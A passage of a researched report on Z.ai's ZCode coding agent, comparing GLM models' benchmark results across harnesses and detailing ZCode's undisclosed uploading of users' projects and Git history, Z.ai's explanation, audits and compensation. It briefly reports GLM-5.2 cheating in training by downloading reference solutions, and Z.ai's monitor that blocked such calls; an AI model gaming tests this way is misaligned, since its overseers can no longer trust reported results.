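| PostTrainBench | 34.3% | 34.1% or 37.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Not stated | Max | PostTrainBench |
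| Code Arena WebDev | 1,593 | 1,654 (Claude Fable 5) | Not stated | Max | Arena.ai |

Whether GLM-5.2 came first on PostTrainBench depends on which score for Opus 4.8 is used. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists 34.1% for Opus 4.8 and puts GLM-5.2 ahead of every other model. Z.ai's own card lists 37.2%, which would put GLM-5.2 second. The safest conclusion is that the two models were about equally good at this task.

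Code Arena uses Elo ratings. GLM-5.2's rating is 61 points below Fable 5's, which means that voters would be expected to prefer GLM-5.2's page about 41% of the time. Voters can judge a page's appearance and try its buttons, but few will notice code that is hard to maintain.

GLM-5.2 trailed its rivals by the most on DeepSWE, scoring 15 points below Opus 4.8 and 23 below GPT-5.5. It was also the cheapest of the three, at an average of $3.92 per attempt, compared with $7.23 for GPT-5.5 and $13.22 for Opus 4.8. Dividing each cost by the share of tasks solved, to account for failed attempts, gives about $8.90 per solved task for GLM-5.2, $10.80 for GPT-5.5 and $22.40 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 cost nearly twice as much as GLM-5.2 per attempt, but only about a fifth more per solved task.

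### Small repairs and changes across a project

*GLM 5.2* (2026) describes an independent test of GLM-5.2 in OpenCode through Z.ai's Coding Plan. The model passed 140 of 453 attempts (31%), but a stricter check confirmed only 101 of those passes (22% of all attempts). The page doesn't give an effort setting. According to its companion page, *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results*, each agent gets three attempts at every task, so the 453 attempts cover 151 tasks.

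This is at most half of Z.ai's 62.1%, but the gap isn't necessarily due to OpenCode, because the tests also used different instructions and probably a different selection of tasks. Despite the low pass rate, GLM-5.2 ranked first among the agents and models on the site at the time, so the tasks or the scoring must have been hard for all of them.

The results for individual projects are more informative. These are the tasks that GLM-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts:

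| Project | Type of work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Vuls, a security scanner | Small, local changes | 4 of 4 in one set, 5 of 10 in another |
| Open Library, a book catalogue | Repairs where failing tests point to the right code | 15 of 20 |
| Flipt, a tool for switching features on and off | Changes across storage, interfaces and login | 3 of 20 |
| Navidrome, a music server | Changes to the database and the interface together | 0 of 5 |
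| qutebrowser, a web browser | Behaviour that depends on the running browser | 0 of 9 |

In the failed tasks on Flipt, GLM-5.2 often made the obvious edit but missed another part of the program that depended on it. In the online shop, this would mean changing what `getOrders()` returns but not the reports pages that use it. Joshi cites a similar finding by Kilo Code, which makes another coding agent. In its test, GLM-5.2 handled bugs inside a single function well but was noticeably weaker when it had to connect code in several files. Since the weakness appeared in separate tests, it probably comes from the model, and ZCode users can expect it too.

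A model can pass a test without solving the problem. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 cheated more often than GLM-5.1 during training, for example by downloading reference solutions from GitHub. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and a second model to judge them. If the second model confirmed that a call was cheating, Z.ai blocked it and returned dummy data. DeepSWE prevents such downloads by cutting off internet access. Z.ai doesn't state on the card whether the agent had internet access in SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from public repositories.

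### GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 and their rivals

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with its main rivals in August. It again used no test in ZCode, and it ran most of the coding tests in Anthropic's Claude Code. The table takes most of its figures from the model card, *GLM-5.3*. The scores on Z.ai's private benchmark come from Verdent and *A deep dive into ZCode*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness for GLM-5.3 |
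|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | Claude Code |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 46.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% | 72.7% | mini-swe-agent |
| Agents' Last Exam, command-line version | 23.8% | 28.5% | 23.8% | 28.6% | Claude Code |
| Z.ai Code Bench | 23.4% | 34.5% | 39.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

Z.ai states that it used Max effort for Agents' Last Exam and the Code Bench. Max is also the default for the other two.

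GLM-5.3 scored 88.2% on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code, 5.5 points above GLM-5.2's 82.7% in the same agent. This is a fairer comparison than the 7.2-point gain over GLM-5.2's 81.0%, which came from a different agent, Terminus-2. The benchmark also no longer separates the best models, since five of the eight in Z.ai's comparison scored between 87.9% and 88.8%.

Scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0 leave more room for improvement. Z.ai measured 28.3% for GLM-5.3 in Claude Code at Max effort and lists 4.6% for GLM-5.2. The two highest scores in the comparison were 33.7% and 34.6%.

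DeepSWE's own leaderboard confirms the improvement. Verdent found GLM-5.3 there at 69%, plus or minus three points, and GLM-5.2 at 44%, both at Max in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 also used a fifth fewer output tokens than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's private Code Bench, but not on DeepSWE, where the two models used about 80,000 and 78,000 tokens per task.

Z.ai's headline claim, which TechNode reported at the launch, was a 50% gain on the Code Bench. The score rose by 11 percentage points, a 47% increase. Copes gives the test little weight because nobody outside the company can repeat it, but found similar improvements in the public results.

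An independent test from mid-August also placed GLM-5.3 near the top. In *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), it scored 94 out of 100 in OpenCode, while Fable 5 scored 96 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 in Codex. GLM-5.3 took 80 minutes and would have cost about $2.59 at normal prices, while Fable 5 took 46 minutes and cost $26.03. Each model ran in a different harness, so gaps this small don't reliably show which model is better. But the result suggests that GLM doesn't need ZCode to do well.

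GLM-5.4, the newest model in ZCode, has much weaker evidence behind it. *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model performs like one with two to three trillion parameters, but Z.ai gave figures only for an experimental model with 30 billion. *GLM-5.4 Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that running a group of the experimental model's layers more than once raised its scores on reasoning tests by 3.3 to 11.3 points. These results support the design, but they don't measure how well GLM-5.4 writes code.

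OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol no longer shows how far GLM-5.4 is from the best models.

### Tests inside ZCode

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, ran GLM-5.2 in ZCode in July. They asked it and two other agents 60 questions about which developer tools to use, in English and Chinese, and collected 1,860 responses without a runtime failure. This is modest evidence that ZCode is reliable, but the study measured recommendations, so it can't show whether the agent writes good code.

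In *实测GLM-5.4*, 李娜 (2026) ran a more demanding test that compared GLM-5.4 in ZCode with GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex on three creative tasks. Each agent had to make a 3D exhibition hall from photographs, a browser game about running an export business and a 60-second explanatory video. After finishing each one, it had to change the result, for example by doubling the size of one exhibition area without moving the others.

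The testers preferred GLM-5.4's work. They liked its game's layout, which kept the map, orders and stock on one screen, and the city behind its exhibition hall. GPT-6.2 Astra's game needed more scrolling but had a separate log of the player's actions. Both videos met the technical requirements and contained the right figures, so the preference was mostly about design. The article doesn't mention blind judging.

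The difference in time was much larger than the difference in quality. GLM-5.4 worked for more than six hours on each task, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed between 21 and 26 minutes. 李娜 gives these figures for the game:

| | GLM-5.4 in ZCode | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 385 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| Calls to the model | 183 | 39 |
| Output tokens | 516,000 | 26,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 2,820 | 667 |
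| Output tokens per second of running time | 22 | 21 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. The two agents produced text at almost the same overall rate, but GLM-5.4 produced about twenty times as much. Faster servers would shorten the wait without changing the amount of text.

The model is probably the main cause of the extra calls, though ZCode could have contributed, for example by asking for more checks. Aleinikov reports that GLM-5.4 is also slow in Claude Code and Codex at its default Max effort, and sometimes runs out of time on trivial requests. Z.ai itself warns of "marathon" thinking. 李娜 doesn't name the effort setting used in the test, so it is unclear how much time a lower one would have saved.

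### What does "tuned for GLM" mean?

According to several descriptions, ZCode is especially well suited to Z.ai's models. Joshi describes its harness as tuned for GLM, and a commenter on ZCode's July Product Hunt listing praises "the tuning that understands the true upper bound of GLM-5.2". "Tuning" could refer to two different kinds of work.

Z.ai could train the model on the harness's tools. One harness's editing tool might take the old text and the new text, while another's takes a patch that marks changed lines with plus and minus signs. A model trained only on the first format may make more mistakes with the second, such as leaving out a sign. Each failed edit requires another call to the model.

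Z.ai could also fit the harness to GLM without changing the model. If developers noticed that GLM often changes a function without checking the code that calls it, they could add an instruction to search for those calls. They could also change the wording of tool descriptions, the order of the context or the point at which the harness shortens a conversation. A different model might not need these changes, and some could make it perform worse.

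Z.ai has disclosed a lot about how it trains models for agent work in general. Copes explains that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in task environments, where the model writes code, runs it and learns from whether it passed. Some tasks involve several days of engineering work. Research agents create the tasks, and another agent checks that a solution exists. The grading programs don't have access to the reference solution, so the model can't succeed merely by copying its form.

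That training should help in any harness. Neither Copes nor *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai trained the models on ZCode's own tools. Z.ai would have a reason not to specialise the models too narrowly, because it sells its subscription for use with more than 20 coding tools. It also chose Claude Code for GLM-5.3's tests, which suggests that the model works well with another company's tools.

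It is also unclear how much Z.ai has tailored ZCode's instructions to GLM. Neither Joshi nor MCP Directory identifies any instructions that address the model's known habits. One test would be to rerun the same tasks with generic instructions. If the score stayed the same, ZCode's own instructions would be adding little.

### One model in different harnesses

The most direct test would run one GLM model in ZCode, Claude Code and OpenCode on the same tasks, with the same effort and time limits. Neither Z.ai's model cards nor the comparisons by Joshi and MCP Directory include such a test.

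Z.ai's Terminal-Bench results are the nearest substitute. The card for GLM-5.2 has one row for Terminus-2 and another for the "best reported harness", which for GLM-5.2 was Claude Code:

| Model | Terminus-2 | "Best reported harness" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 82.7% | +1.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.5% | 69.0% | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 78.9% | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 83.4% | −0.6 |
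| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 70.7% | −3.3 |

GLM-5.2 scores four points below Opus 4.8 in one column and almost four points above it in the other, so quoting only one column can make either model look better.

The columns differ in test conditions as well as harness. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, it removed the overall time limit, allowed longer responses and averaged five runs. In Terminus-2, it set a four-hour limit. The extra time alone could explain a gain of 1.7 points. The second column's name is also odd, since three of the five models scored lower there than in Terminus-2. Their scores probably come from separate tests under different conditions.

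MCP Directory cites a security test by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools. The task was to find flaws that let users open other people's data by changing a number in a request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 28% on F1, a measure that falls when an agent misses real flaws or reports false ones. Semgrep nevertheless concluded that "the harness still matters more than the model", but warned that this was a single run on one task and one dataset.

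Even a direct comparison would show only whether ZCode is a better harness for GLM, not whether Z.ai tuned it for GLM. A good harness might help every model. To separate these effects, a tester would need a second model, as in this table with invented scores:

| | Claude Code | ZCode | Gain in ZCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
| Claude | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Here ZCode helps both models, and the extra six points for GLM would be evidence that ZCode suits GLM especially well. The test would need many tasks and several runs, because on a benchmark of DeepSWE's size, with one run in each harness, chance alone could easily put the scores five points apart.

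### Other companies' models in ZCode

ZCode's support for outside models makes such a test possible. Joshi lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among the providers whose API keys ZCode accepts, along with OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. Users can also connect any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, including one running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

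This kind of connection guarantees only that requests and responses get through. Claude may work less well in ZCode than in Claude Code, whose instructions Anthropic wrote for Claude, but neither Joshi nor MCP Directory measured this. There is also little financial reason to try Claude in ZCode. *ZCode*, a set of notes on July's Hacker News discussion, concludes that ZCode's pricing favours only GLM.

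The reverse combination, running GLM inside Claude Code through Z.ai's subscription, is more popular with reviewers. Joshi prefers it to ZCode, and would use GLM-5.2 for single-file bugs and routine code while reserving Opus 4.8 for changes that cross several files. MCP Directory also recommends it as a way to test GLM in a familiar harness.

### What reviewers found

Copes's trial on a website with more than 1,700 posts succeeded, but the task was easy. GLM-5.3, at Low effort, found real problems in the latest post but did not have to change any code, so the trial can't show how reliable its edits are. Copes would keep ZCode for second opinions and regular checks, but wouldn't move important work to it while the application is so new.

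In a July comparison of ZCode and GLM-5.2 with Claude Code and Opus 4.8, Joshi is more critical of GLM-5.2 than of ZCode. Joshi found ZCode's window well designed and Anthropic's desktop application full of bugs. For production code, though, Joshi prefers a terminal inside an editor and would use ZCode mainly for games and personal websites. Joshi also complains that GLM sometimes invents plans and does less well on tasks with many tool calls.

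Joshi's review puts ZCode's cost per finished task at about a quarter of Claude Code's, which goes further than its evidence. The closest support is Braintrust's test of finding facts in long texts, which involved no finished programming tasks. On DeepSWE, Opus 4.8 cost about 2.5 times as much per solved task as GLM-5.2 in the same harness at pay-as-you-go prices. The ratio will be different for subscribers.

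Users disagree just as much. MCP Directory quotes one who ran several agents on GLM-5.2 at Max all day in ZCode and said they needed less watching than Claude. Another commenter wrote that GLM-5.2 was "by no measure" as good as Opus. Some users also saw Chinese text in the model's reasoning although its summaries were in English. These reports can reveal problems worth checking, but they don't show how common the problems are, because people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

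### What public pull requests can show

For *ZCode*, Amplifying collected 359 pull requests in October from 142 public repositories that credited the agent. One, for the colibri project, sped up a step in a language model's attention by replacing a full sort with a partial selection. Another added a Brazilian Portuguese translation to a writing tool.

Repository owners merged 920 of the 1,096 ZCode pull requests counted in the eight weeks to November 15, or 83.9%. The merge rate was 91.7% in Amplifying's earlier, smaller snapshot, which covered the eight weeks to October 4. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that ZCode got worse, because the later count may include different people and projects.

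In a sample of merged pull requests, 60.8% changed a test file. This is encouraging because developers who want dependable code usually add tests, but the figure includes changes that delete a test or weaken it until the new code passes. It also leaves out changes that rightly needed no test, such as documentation fixes. The figure is the same in both snapshots, so it probably describes work from the summer and can't be used to judge GLM-5.4.

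A merge is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because only 6.3% of merged pull requests had any review record on GitHub. In a separate sample of 120 from August, another person had reviewed a quarter. Half of the merges in that sample happened within 20 minutes, and the median for those without a review was about 11 minutes. Many of these developers were probably accepting their own agent's work in their own projects. They could have tested the code on their computers before opening the pull request, but GitHub wouldn't record that.

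The data also contains few of ZCode's failures, because no pull request appears when a developer throws the agent's changes away. It leaves out private and unlabelled work too. The sample isn't random, since Amplifying took the most recent search results from each four-week period.

A small number of people can also change the results. In November, 115 people had opened the 432 most recent pull requests that Amplifying sampled, an average of almost four each. Between the October and November snapshots, the share of work by authors in China rose from 44% to 64%, and TypeScript's share of the code fell from 40% to 19%. Changes that large within a month suggest the percentages depend heavily on who is in the sample.

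A merged change can still be wrong. If the shop's developer merged an upgrade that broke the untested refund page, the upgrade would count as a success in Amplifying's data. A better study would track each change for several months, record whether someone had to reverse or repair it, and compare the results with those for similar changes made by people and by other agents.

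## What did ZCode upload from users' computers, and what changed afterwards?

Until September 2026, ZCode packaged users' private projects and tried to upload them to Z.ai's cloud storage. It did this in the background without telling users, whichever permission mode they had chosen.

### A 313 MB file

A paying user who blogs as ferstar found the uploads by accident while freeing up space on a laptop. ZCode's data folder had grown to more than 700 MB. On September 18, ferstar reported in *Inside ZCode* (2026) that the folder contained a 313 MB encrypted file and a record of its status. According to this record, ZCode had made the file from 345 MB of a commercial project and had failed to upload it 564 times.

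That archive never left the laptop. In *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波*, an article for the Chinese financial site Caijing, 古月 (2026) attributes the failures to the file's size. ferstar then tested a small public repository. This time, Stan reported, the server accepted the snapshot, which contained 538 files and was about 15 KB.

Other users searched their own computers. 林克 and 郑好's *智谱ZCode偷传代码风波追踪* (2026), an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the developer Feng Ruohang repeated ferstar's investigation. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) describes what the maintainer of ZCode WebUI, a community project, found. Chengming Technology, a small office software company in Taiyuan, gave its figures to the Chinese business news outlet 红星资本局 for *智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复* (2026).

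| Who checked | What they found | Evidence that the server received it |
|---|---|---|
| ferstar | A 313 MB snapshot of a commercial project | None; 564 failed attempts |
| ferstar | A 15 KB snapshot of a public repository | Server accepted it |
| Feng Ruohang | Snapshot records for four projects | At least one marked as accepted |
| Maintainer of ZCode WebUI | Snapshot files for 12 projects | Ten uploads confirmed by the server |
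| Chengming Technology | 34,549 files from six projects, about 425 MB | The company's own statement |

The acceptance marks are good evidence, because ZCode wrote them only after the server had confirmed an upload. Chengming's figures are less certain. China Newsweek's *“发生得很突然”，机密信息被泄露？* (2026) reports that Chengming's largest upload was 410 MB. If ferstar's 313 MB archive failed because of its size, the 410 MB upload should have failed too, unless the limit varied between uploads.

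Nobody outside Z.ai knows how many people the uploads affected. Z.ai spoke only of "some users". ZCode had about two million users by mid-September, according to a brokerage report that 古月 cites.

### How ZCode made and sent a snapshot

ferstar unpacked the application's code and reconstructed the process:

1. ZCode asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server sent back temporary credentials, a size limit and an encryption key.
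2. ZCode packed the project into a compressed archive and encrypted it.
3. ZCode sent the archive directly to a storage service run by Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider.
4. The storage service notified Z.ai that the archive had arrived.

Feng found that ZCode checked with the server each time the user sent a prompt, and made a snapshot only if the server's response allowed it. Z.ai could therefore start or stop the collection from its own servers, without releasing a new version of ZCode.

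Accounts differ on what else triggered a snapshot. Stan says it was an update to the Repo Wiki, an AI-written guide to the project, while 林克 and 郑好 say it was the end of a task. Both could be right if ZCode updated the Wiki whenever a task ended. ferstar counted up to 62 snapshots in one busy session. After ferstar deleted the waiting archive by hand, ZCode made a new one within half an hour.

### What was in the archive?

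ZCode left an unencrypted list of the archive's contents on the laptop. It named 42,411 files, and DoNews reported how ferstar broke them down by size:

| Part of the project | Share of the snapshot | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `.git/lfs` | 56.8% | Large files, such as images, that Git stores separately |
| `.git/objects` | 29.6% | Current and earlier versions of the project's files |
| `.git/logs` | 0.2% | A local record of branch movements, including work the developer later discarded |
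| Everything else | 13.4% | The current source code and documents |

Git data therefore made up 86.6% of the snapshot. It is often more sensitive than the current code. Suppose a developer of the online shop wrote the database password into `config.js` in March, committed the file and removed the password in April. The current file is harmless, but anyone who has the `.git` folder can run this command:

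```
git log -p -- config.js
```

Git then prints every recorded change to the file, including the line with the password. If the shop still uses that password, deleting it from the code doesn't protect it. The `.git` folder can also reveal the names of internal servers and of branches the developer never shared.

ZCode had filters that should have kept some secrets out. It skipped files with endings such as `.pem` and `.key`, which often hold cryptographic keys, and files over 1 MB. But it applied its rules in order, and the rule that admitted Git data came first. In simplified form:

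```
if the file is inside .git:             include it
else if it is a key file:               leave it out
else if it is larger than 1 MB:         leave it out
else:                                   include it
```

A key file that someone had once committed therefore went into the archive as part of the history, even though the filter would have rejected it in the project folder. The order also explains how an archive with a 1 MB limit per file could reach 313 MB. Each snapshot also included ZCode's global configuration, which was unrelated to the project.

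### Why could only Z.ai open it?

ZCode used a common method called envelope encryption, which involves two kinds of key:

```
K            = a new random key
archive.enc  = the archive, encrypted with K            (AES-256-CTR)
locked_key   = K, encrypted with Z.ai's public key      (RSA-OAEP)
```

Anyone with the public key can encrypt K, but decrypting it requires the matching private key, which Z.ai kept on its server. ferstar tried every private key on the laptop, and none worked. Neither the project's owner nor the ZCode application could open the archive of the owner's files.

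The encryption protected the code from someone who intercepted the upload or broke into the storage service without the private key, but not from Z.ai.

ferstar concludes that such a key has only one purpose, which is to let the server read the code whenever it wants. This goes a little further than the evidence, because a server that writes a guide to a project has to read the project. But the design is a poor fit for the other purpose Z.ai gave, restoring earlier versions. A program that restores files on a laptop needs to be able to open its own backups there.

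### Two settings that didn't stop the uploads

Two switches in ZCode looked relevant, and a cautious user might well have turned both off. ferstar traced each one through the code:

| Setting | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| "Optimise experience" | Whether Z.ai could use the data to train models |
| "Repository snapshot indexing" | Whether the server made a searchable index of a snapshot after receiving it |

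Neither affected the packing or the upload. ZCode loaded the snapshot component every time it started, and the only condition was that the user had logged in. A bug report in Z.ai's public feedback repository supports this. According to Novaknown, the user who filed it had the indexing setting off, yet the storage service still accepted snapshots. Chengming told China Newsweek that it had never turned on the indexing feature.

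Users couldn't have learned about the snapshots from the privacy policy either. The June 15 version covered text, files and code that users submitted in conversation, but ZCode sent the snapshots without anyone submitting them. 林克 and 郑好 add that the policy included a promise to notify users separately and ask for their consent if a new feature collected information for an unrelated purpose.

A court or regulator would have to decide whether Z.ai broke Chinese law. DoNews cites the Personal Information Protection Law, which requires clear notice, informed consent and collecting no more data than the purpose needs. Most source code isn't personal information, so that law wouldn't cover it, but Git also records the name and email address of each commit's author. A company may have a stronger claim under trade secret rules. DoNews also argues that an employee who accepts ZCode's terms has no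 authority to give away the employer's code.

Other companies' coding tools have also sent data that users didn't expect. In July a researcher called cereblab showed that xAI's Grok Build uploaded whole projects to Google's cloud storage, including passwords and files that the user had told the AI not to read. Turning off the "improve the model" option didn't stop the uploads. Elon Musk promised that xAI would delete all the uploaded data, and the company disabled the uploads through a change on its servers. Anthropic's Claude Code collected far less. It checked for signs such as a Chinese time zone or a proxy server and reported the result in hidden characters in its system prompt. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was a deliberate experiment to detect account abuse and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). 林克 and 郑好, who compare the three cases, note that all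 of them came to light through chance or outside researchers, not through regulators or industry audits.

### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on the evening of September 18 in its official Feishu group. It gave more detail on September 21 in a statement that DoNews printed in full. Its main points compare with the other evidence as follows:

| Z.ai's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The cause was a feature that indexes code on the user's computer | ZCode sent whole archives to the cloud |
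| Generating a Repo Wiki page could trigger an upload | ZCode also made snapshots before ordinary prompts |
| Users were affected because the feature was on by default | Turning off the related settings didn't help |
| Z.ai destroyed the data once the Wiki page was ready | Outsiders had no way to check |
| Z.ai never used the data to train models | The published audit results don't cover this |
| Z.ai had fixed the problem by the evening of September 18 | ferstar later tested a new version and saw no uploads |

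Z.ai's server needed some code to generate the Repo Wiki, but this does not explain why it needed the Git history. According to ZCode's documentation, the Wiki does not read Git data and uses only a filtered selection of the code. If so, at least 86.6% of ferstar's archive was useless for the Wiki. Z.ai promised to destroy data after generating the Wiki, but when ZCode made a snapshot before an ordinary prompt, there may have been no Wiki page to generate. Z.ai did not specify when it deleted those archives.

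ZCode's changelog for version 3.12.2, dated September 16, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot uploads". Z.ai's engineers therefore knew about the uploads and were working on them two days before ferstar's post, so the uploads are unlikely to have been an accident. 林克 and 郑好 report that the entry disappeared after the controversy began. The entry is compatible with Z.ai's claim that the uploads served the Wiki, but its removal made the company's account harder to check.

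Zhang Bingsheng, a cybersecurity researcher at Zhejiang University, told China Newsweek that uploading Git history before an AI changes code is common because it lets the user recover from a bad edit. Zhang added that asking for consent at every step would make the agent too slow. But Git already keeps the history on the user's computer, and Z.ai could have asked for consent once. In the same magazine's *明星公司，摊上事儿了* (2026), the AI investor Guo Tao said that permission to read a project on the user's computer doesn't imply permission to copy it to a server. Guo recommended building the index locally, sending only the code that the model needs, and leaving out Git history and keys by default.

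The snapshots would have been useful for training models. A project's history links each change to a reason, and a snapshot before every prompt, combined with a record of what the user later undid, would show which of the agent's edits people rejected. Private projects also make good tests, because models haven't seen them before. 林克 and 郑好 describe training as a possible motive but doubt that it was the main one. They argue that a company seeking training data would more sensibly have collected prompts and code changes, and would not have paid to store hundreds of megabytes of images. They think an aggressive product decision and careless engineering fit the evidence better. Their argument is reasonable, but a feature that began for another reason could still have supplied training data later.

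### The repair

On September 19, Z.ai released version 3.14.0, which removed the Repo Wiki and the code that made and uploaded snapshots. The changelog described this as a fix for "abnormal" uploads by the Wiki.

Chengming detected uploads in the early hours of September 18, the day of the apology, and Z.ai announced the repair that evening. The detections therefore don't show that uploads continued after the repair, as some reports suggested. They do show that version 3.12.3, which Chengming's client had installed on September 16, still sent snapshots.

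ferstar later tested the new client and saw no scan of the whole project, no new archive and no upload, according to 氪研社's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026). Because the researcher who exposed the problem ran this test, it is the most convincing evidence that the uploads have stopped.

Z.ai also promised that nothing would leave a user's computer unless the user started the process. The agent still sends code to the model's provider whenever it works on a task, so Z.ai evidently counts the user's prompt as starting that process.

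On September 20, Z.ai separately announced that its platform for developers who call its models directly would stop storing the inputs and outputs of model calls. The exceptions were batch jobs, uploaded files and data that the law requires it to keep. This policy wouldn't have prevented the snapshots, because ZCode sent them to a storage service rather than a model.

### What the two audits could establish

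Z.ai invited two organisations to check the repair: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company. The academy found no data in `zcode-prod`, the storage area that had received the snapshots. NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it. Both found that version 3.14.0 no longer contained the Repo Wiki or the code for making snapshots, and NSFOCUS found no other feature that could send a project's files out.

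These findings are useful evidence about the new client, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the old data. Suppose the server received the online shop's archive on September 10. Z.ai could have deleted it within a minute, or an employee could have opened it, copied the code to a different server and deleted the original a week later. Either way, the storage area would have been empty on September 21, and the auditors would have reported the same result. The empty storage area therefore doesn't rule out that someone at Z.ai copied users' code, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

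Other records could help answer the question. An access log would show who had downloaded an archive and when, and a record of the private key's use would show whether anyone had decrypted it. An auditor would also need to check backups and any other servers that had handled the data. Logs from Alibaba Cloud would be stronger evidence than Z.ai's own, if Alibaba kept them. Stan reported that Z.ai had promised a full assessment report, where these details would belong.

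Companies had good reason to demand that Z.ai delete the data, but once the archives were gone, users needed separate records to find out which of their files had reached the server.

### What the source code contains

Z.ai published ZCode's source code on GitHub on September 21, in the repository `zai-org/ZCode`. By the end of the month it had updated the code to version 3.14.3, according to *Zhipu’s ZCode deletes data and announces compensation after data upload controversy* (Wu, 2026). The code is licensed under Apache 2.0. In November, at least one tracker of coding agents still had an outdated listing that showed no public repository for ZCode.

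Developers can check in the repository that the snapshot code is gone, and ferstar confirmed that it is. The repository contains only the program that runs on the user's computer, so developers can't use it to check what Z.ai's servers do with the data they receive.

When ferstar examined the repository, it had only two commits. Companies often leave out the internal history when they publish software, partly because it may contain secrets. Here, that history could have shown when Z.ai added the uploads, who approved them and why the filters let Git data through. Developers who kept an old installer can still study how the earlier versions behaved, as ferstar did before the release, but they can't learn from it why Z.ai made those decisions.

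Z.ai also continued to offer a closed version. 古月 reported that the open version didn't include the discounts and free tokens, which gives users a reason to choose the closed one. Most people also install a finished program instead of building it from source. To prove that the finished program matches the published code, Z.ai would need to support reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the code and get exactly the same program.

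### Claims and compensation

Nearly 400 developers joined online groups to seek redress. Some wanted refunds, and others wanted to know whether Z.ai had received their code.

Chengming made the most detailed public demands. On September 19 it sent Z.ai a letter with 12 requests, including deletion of all copies and backups, a log of everyone who had viewed or downloaded its data, proof of deletion and an explanation of how Z.ai stored the private key. It set a deadline of October 10 and reserved the right to sue. Chengming said the snapshots contained database passwords and employees' personal information, and it replaced all its passwords and keys.

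Chengming also asked whether its data had left China. It had signed a contract with Z.ai's company in Beijing, but ZCode sent its requests to a company registered in Singapore. DoNews pointed out that, according to the English privacy policy, Z.ai usually processes personal data in Singapore. Chinese law sets extra conditions for sending personal data abroad, such as an official security assessment or a standard contract. None of this shows where the snapshots were, because a company registered in Singapore can use servers in China.

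Z.ai contacted Chengming to arrange talks, but when 红星资本局 asked about the letter, a Z.ai employee called the matter "false information". Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, also asked the social network Xiaohongshu to remove a user's post that accused ZCode of stealing code, according to the technology site 快科技 in *造谣踢到铁板上！智谱创始人唐杰亲自上小红书投诉网友造谣侵权* (2026). In his complaint, Tang called the accusation baseless and objected to an AI-altered picture of him.

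Another business user, whom 氪研社 calls Zhang Nan, said ZCode had packaged and uploaded code and server passwords from the company's projects. The company had used ZCode on nine private repositories and four projects that were already live. The company sent Z.ai a letter and, in late September, was considering a lawsuit. It is unclear whether Z.ai met Chengming's deadline, or whether any court or regulator has since taken up the matter.

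Some customers stopped using ZCode. The founder of a company with just over ten employees had moved its main work to GLM in August, and banned ZCode after the news. According to a social media post that 古月 cites, another company blocked ZCode and temporarily blocked the cloud provider that had stored the snapshots.

Z.ai gave every user an extra reset of the weekly quota on September 18 and announced further compensation ten days later. Paying customers received four more weekly resets and four resets of the five-hour limit. Z.ai also offered 100,000 packages of 100 million tokens each day from September 28 to October 7, open to all users, as the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *智谱ZCode再公布新补偿方案* (2026). The total was a million packages, for a product with about two million users. The compensation was the same whether or not Z.ai had received a user's code.

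Outside scrutiny of ZCode continued after the repair and led to October's security advisory about MCP servers, a separate problem.

People who used ZCode before version 3.14.0 can look for old snapshot records in the folder `~/.zcode/v2/checkpoints`. If the records are still there, they include a list of what ZCode packed and a status record that may show whether the server accepted it. An empty folder doesn't rule out an upload, because the records may have disappeared since. In either case, it is sensible to replace any password or key that was ever in the project's Git history.
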